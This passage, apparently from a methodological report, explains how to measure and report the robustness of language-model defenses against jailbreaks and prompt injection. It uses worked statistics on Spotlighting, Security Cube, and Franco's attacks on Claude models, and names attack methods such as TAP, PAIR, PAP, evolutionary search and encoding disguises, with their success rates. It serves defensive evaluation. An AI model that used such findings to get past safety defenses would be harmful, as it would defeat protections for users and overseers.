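| Attacker's knowledge and access | What the attacker knew about the defense and what each attempt revealed | MELON lowered one search's success rate by 24 points, but only by 5 once the search knew its design |
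| Algorithm and tuning | Code, settings, attacker model, and the work spent adapting them to this defense | Two attacks called GCG can differ 200-fold in the length of their search |
| Budget and success curve | The success rate at every budget up to the limit, with attacker-model calls counted separately | The stronger attack at 5 target calls may be the weaker one at 100 |
| Undefended baseline | The same attack and budget on the same model without the defense | An attack that never worked can't show that a defense works |
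| Judge | Missed successes and false positives, for each target and attack | Uneven errors can make equally safe models look different |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, number of runs, and the result for each behavior | Small tests can miss moderate changes or suggest false ones |
| False refusals and lost usefulness | Harmless requests refused and ordinary tasks completed, with and without the defense | A defense that blocks everything has a perfect success rate |
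| Human effort | The number of people, their experience, and all their hours, including unsuccessful ones | People find weaknesses that programs miss, and their time is part of an attack's cost |
| Failed attacks | Every attack tried, with its success rate on the undefended model | Readers can judge how hard the tester tried |

Readers can use the judge's error rates to correct a result. With one attempt per behavior, the earlier formula for judge error rearranges to

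$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

In the earlier example, a judge scored two equally safe systems at 46% and 60%. The formula corrects both scores to 50%, but only if the judge's error rates are measured separately on each system. Using the judge's average error rates for both would leave a false difference between them.

Failed attacks are the main evidence that a defense works. Nasr and colleagues point out that no experiment can prove a defense robust, so a tester can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. They advise academics who design a defense to spend some time attacking it by hand, and to release code and a simple interface so that others can try too.

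### A worked case: Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini

One result from Nasr and colleagues shows how much the extra fields add. They tested Spotlighting, which marks trusted text with delimiters, on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. They attacked it in 80 scenarios with AgentDojo's static prompt and with their own evolutionary search. The intervals below are calculated from their figures.

| Measurement | Without Spotlighting | With Spotlighting |
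|---|---|---|
| Success of static prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Success of search, up to 800 queries | 75% | 47% |
| 95% interval for the search | 65% to 83% | 37% to 58% |
| Median queries, successful scenarios only | 58 | 73.5 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 72.2% | 76.3% |

The static prompt's 0% success rate with Spotlighting provides no evidence about the defense, because the prompt also failed without Spotlighting. A paper that left out this baseline would make the defense look excellent. Adding a confidence interval wouldn't correct that impression, because no successes in 80 scenarios gives an upper limit of only 3.7%.

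The search broke 60 of the 80 scenarios without Spotlighting and about 38 with it, a drop of 27.5 percentage points. Because both tests used the same scenarios, the 95% interval for the drop depends on how many scenarios the search broke in both. The interval is 18 to 37 points if the search also broke all 38 without Spotlighting, and 9 to 46 points if the overlap was as small as possible. Separate samples of scenarios would have given an interval of 13 to 42 points. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop at either extreme of overlap, but publishing the result for each scenario would let readers calculate the interval.

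The median number of queries rose by only 27% with Spotlighting, but this understates the defense's effect because the median leaves out failures. With Spotlighting, the search failed on more than half of the 80 scenarios, so the median over all of them is above 800 queries. He and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each failure as the full budget when they average target calls. By that method, failures alone add 420 queries to the average with Spotlighting and 200 without it.

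The medians give one more point on each success curve. Half of the successes without Spotlighting came within 58 queries, so the search had broken about 38% of scenarios by then. With Spotlighting, the search had broken only about 24% after 73 queries. Spotlighting therefore also helped against an attacker with a much smaller budget.

Nasr and colleagues ran the search only once per scenario, so we know less about what a more persistent attacker could do. If the search were equally likely to break every scenario in each run, four runs would break 99.6% without Spotlighting and 92% with it, a gap of about 7 points. If it always broke the same scenarios, the gap would stay at 27.5 points. We can't distinguish these cases with one run per scenario.

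Spotlighting did not visibly reduce task completion on this model. The completion rates are consistent with 70 of 97 tasks without spotlighting and 74 with it, but with so few tasks, the true change could be anywhere from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 16.

In the human contest, people also got past Spotlighting in one scenario on GPT-5 Mini, where 0.4% or 0.9% of submissions succeeded, depending on how much reasoning the model did. The results table doesn't include what information the search had about Spotlighting, so the 47% may not apply to an attacker who has studied the defense.

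The results on other models matter most. Spotlighting changed the search's success rate by at most three percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and MetaSecAlign. Because the search broke nearly every scenario on those models, a benefit might have appeared only as extra queries, but the median number of queries barely changed (13 to 14, 14 to 14 and 37 to 37, respectively). With Spotlighting, Llama 3.3 also completed fewer ordinary tasks (39%, down from 57%). A designer who published only the GPT-5 Mini results would have made Spotlighting look much more useful than it was.

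### Where the recommendations conflict

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, also argue that one success rate isn't enough. Their framework, Security Cube, scores attacks, defenses and judges on more than a dozen measures, including cost, transfer between models and loss of usefulness. They used it to test 13 published attacks on ten models, and five defenses on two of those models.

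Security Cube measures a defense by its relative reduction in the attack success rate:

$$\nu = \frac{\alpha - \alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

Here α is the success rate without the defense and α<sub>d</sub> is the rate with it. The score accounts for the undefended baseline but doesn't show how large it was. On Llama 3 8B, a protective system prompt called SelfReminder scored 100% against Best-of-N and 79% against ReNeLLM. Best-of-N had succeeded on only 11% of behaviors without the defense, while ReNeLLM's rate fell from 66% to 14%. The lower score therefore came from a much larger drop in the attack's success rate. For the static prompt on GPT-5 Mini, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. A tester should report both rates and let readers calculate the ratio.

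Xu and colleagues also disagree with Nasr and colleagues about how to combine results from several attacks. Xu and colleagues rank Hidden State Guard, which detects attacks from a model's internal representations, as the most effective of their five defenses because it stopped most of the attacks almost completely. Nasr and colleagues hold that a defense isn't robust if any adaptive attack breaks it.

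Whether a report uses the average over attacks or the maximum can affect how defenses rank. On a Mistral model, Hidden State Guard's average score over the 13 attacks was 88%, compared with 71% for Circuit Breakers. But the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker succeeded on about 52% of behaviors against Hidden State Guard, while the best attack against Circuit Breakers succeeded on about 43%. That gap could be chance, but Hidden State Guard no longer has the lead. Chouldechova and colleagues' framework allows either measure, as long as the tester states which one was used and it fits the claim. The average fits claims about attackers who pick a method blindly. If attackers can find out which method works, the maximum is the better fit.

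The hardest conflict is that tailoring attacks to each defense makes them stronger but makes the results harder to compare. Security Cube runs the same attacks on every defense, which allows comparison but leaves out attacks built for a particular defense. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that defenses based on internal representations still need such tests. Nasr and colleagues chose their attacks to suit each defense and warn against comparing the results. An evaluation can include both kinds of attack if it reports them separately, using the shared attacks to compare defenses and the tailored attack to support a claim about how well one defense holds up.

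Security Cube's measures of judges include the difference between the attack success rates found by the judge and by people. False positives and missed successes can cancel out in this measure, as they largely did for JailbreakBench's judge in Mu's test. Xu and colleagues also report accuracy and agreement between judges, which help, but error rates for each target and attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting, are better for comparing defenses.

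### What developers and governments disclose

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' safety tests, states that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. An outside benchmark makes it harder for a developer to choose convenient attacks. But a comparison with other models doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

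Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized the 319-page card, reports that adaptive prompt injections in coding had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Stating the attempt budget is good practice, but readers also need to know the denominator of the success rate. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken, the defense is very strong against that attack. If it is the share of successful attempts, and every attempt had the same independent chance, the attacker would break about 56% of scenarios within 200 attempts.

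Companies and researchers can also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic rejected a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. The company found that some outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information that offered no meaningful help in causing harm. HarmBench counts any clear attempt to carry out the request as a success, so an answer could be a jailbreak by its standard but not by Anthropic's.

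The UK AI Security Institute gives useful details about human effort by reporting how long its experts needed to break two systems for one kind of misuse, and whether they had to invent a new attack. The institute says its trends report isn't meant to compare particular models or developers, and it withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. Evaluators can withhold dangerous prompts and still publish counts, budgets, error rates and intervals.

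*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is a more detailed public example. Franco ran four kinds of automated attack on Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with 7,826 harmful requests. The first version, from June 2026, counted an attack as a success when two of three judge models agreed. TAP succeeded on 11.5% of requests against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5. One judge had marked nearly every response it received as a success, so Franco later required four of five judges to agree, and the rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%.

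The later version also added Fable 5.1 and reported results for every level of agreement. The table combines TAP with PAP, an attack that rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive.

| Judges who had to agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

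Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate under every judging rule, but Opus 4.8 looks more vulnerable than Fable 5.1 under the loosest rule and less vulnerable under the stricter ones. With 15,652 attempts on each model, sampling error is less than half a percentage point, so the judging rule affects the measured rate far more than the number of requests does. A paper that reported only a confidence interval would leave out most of the uncertainty.

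Franco also reports how often each model responded at all, which was 91% of attempts for Opus 4.8, 76% for Fable 5.1 and 56% for Fable 5. Among attempts that got a response, TAP succeeded at almost the same rate against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Franco concludes that Fable 5's apparent advantage against TAP comes largely from not answering. But each model answered a different set of prompts, so the adjusted rates aren't strictly comparable. Declining to answer a harmful request is also a legitimate way to stop an attack. It matters more whether Fable 5 also fails to answer harmless requests, which the test set can't show because it contains only harmful ones.

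Franco reports that a technical fault stopped the PAIR test of Fable 5 about halfway through, and that the PAIR test of Fable 5.1 was abandoned because of its cost. The five judges saw only responses that another model had already flagged, so they could remove false positives but not recover successful attacks that model had missed.

Other fields need more caution. Franco calls TAP and PAIR "adaptive", but both are fixed attackers here. TAP also searched for only three rounds instead of its designers' ten, so Franco's finding that further rounds add little rests on a very short search. For a set of six disguises, such as encoding the request, Franco reports success rates of 0.17% and 0.04% per attempt. With six attempts per request, the rates per request could be as high as 1.0% and 0.2%, which is still low.

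### Good uses for a fixed attacker

Developers can use a fixed attacker for regression tests, which repeat the same attack on each new version of a model to check that nothing has become worse. A rise in the success rate is a warning even if the attack is far from the strongest available. A fall is weaker evidence of improvement, because the developer may have fixed only what that attack exploits. In Franco's results, PAP's success rate rose from 0.4% on Fable 5 to 7.6% on Fable 5.1, while TAP's rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, an improvement that a single overall figure would have hidden.

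A regression test has to keep the whole attacker the same, but Franco's used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5. Franco accepts that the newer model may explain some of PAP's larger rise, but expects a better attacker to help TAP and PAP about equally, which would limit how much it could explain. The newer model could have helped PAP more, though, because PAP gets only one try and depends entirely on how well the attacker model writes, while TAP can recover from a poor first prompt. Running the newer model against Fable 5 would show whether it did.

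A count of working jailbreaks has similar problems. 0DIN's *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* gives the security vendor's counts for successive Claude models: 130 for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The falling counts suggest progress, but the last one is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to Fable 5 before it finished testing. A fair comparison would use only the attacks that 0DIN tried on all three models.

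Fixed attackers can also screen out weak defenses. If one breaks a defense, the designer can fix or abandon that defense without paying expert red-teamers to test it. This works only with attacks that succeed on the undefended model, and these differ between models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an attack called LLM-Adaptive succeeded on 91% to 99% of behaviors against six of the ten models, but failed on every behavior against three others, including OpenAI's o1-mini. Another attack, ReNeLLM, succeeded on 68.5% of behaviors against o1-mini but on none against Qwen2.5-Max. A tester should therefore try several attacks on the undefended model first and screen with the ones that work.

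The third use of a fixed attacker is controlled comparison. To learn whether a filter's threshold or the wording of a protective prompt makes a difference, a designer can change only that and rerun the same attack with the same budget and judge. This works best for versions of the same defense, because different kinds of defense may interfere with the attack in different ways. Even then, repeatedly choosing the version with the lowest attack success rate fits the defense to that attacker, so the designer should test the final version with an attack that wasn't used to choose it.
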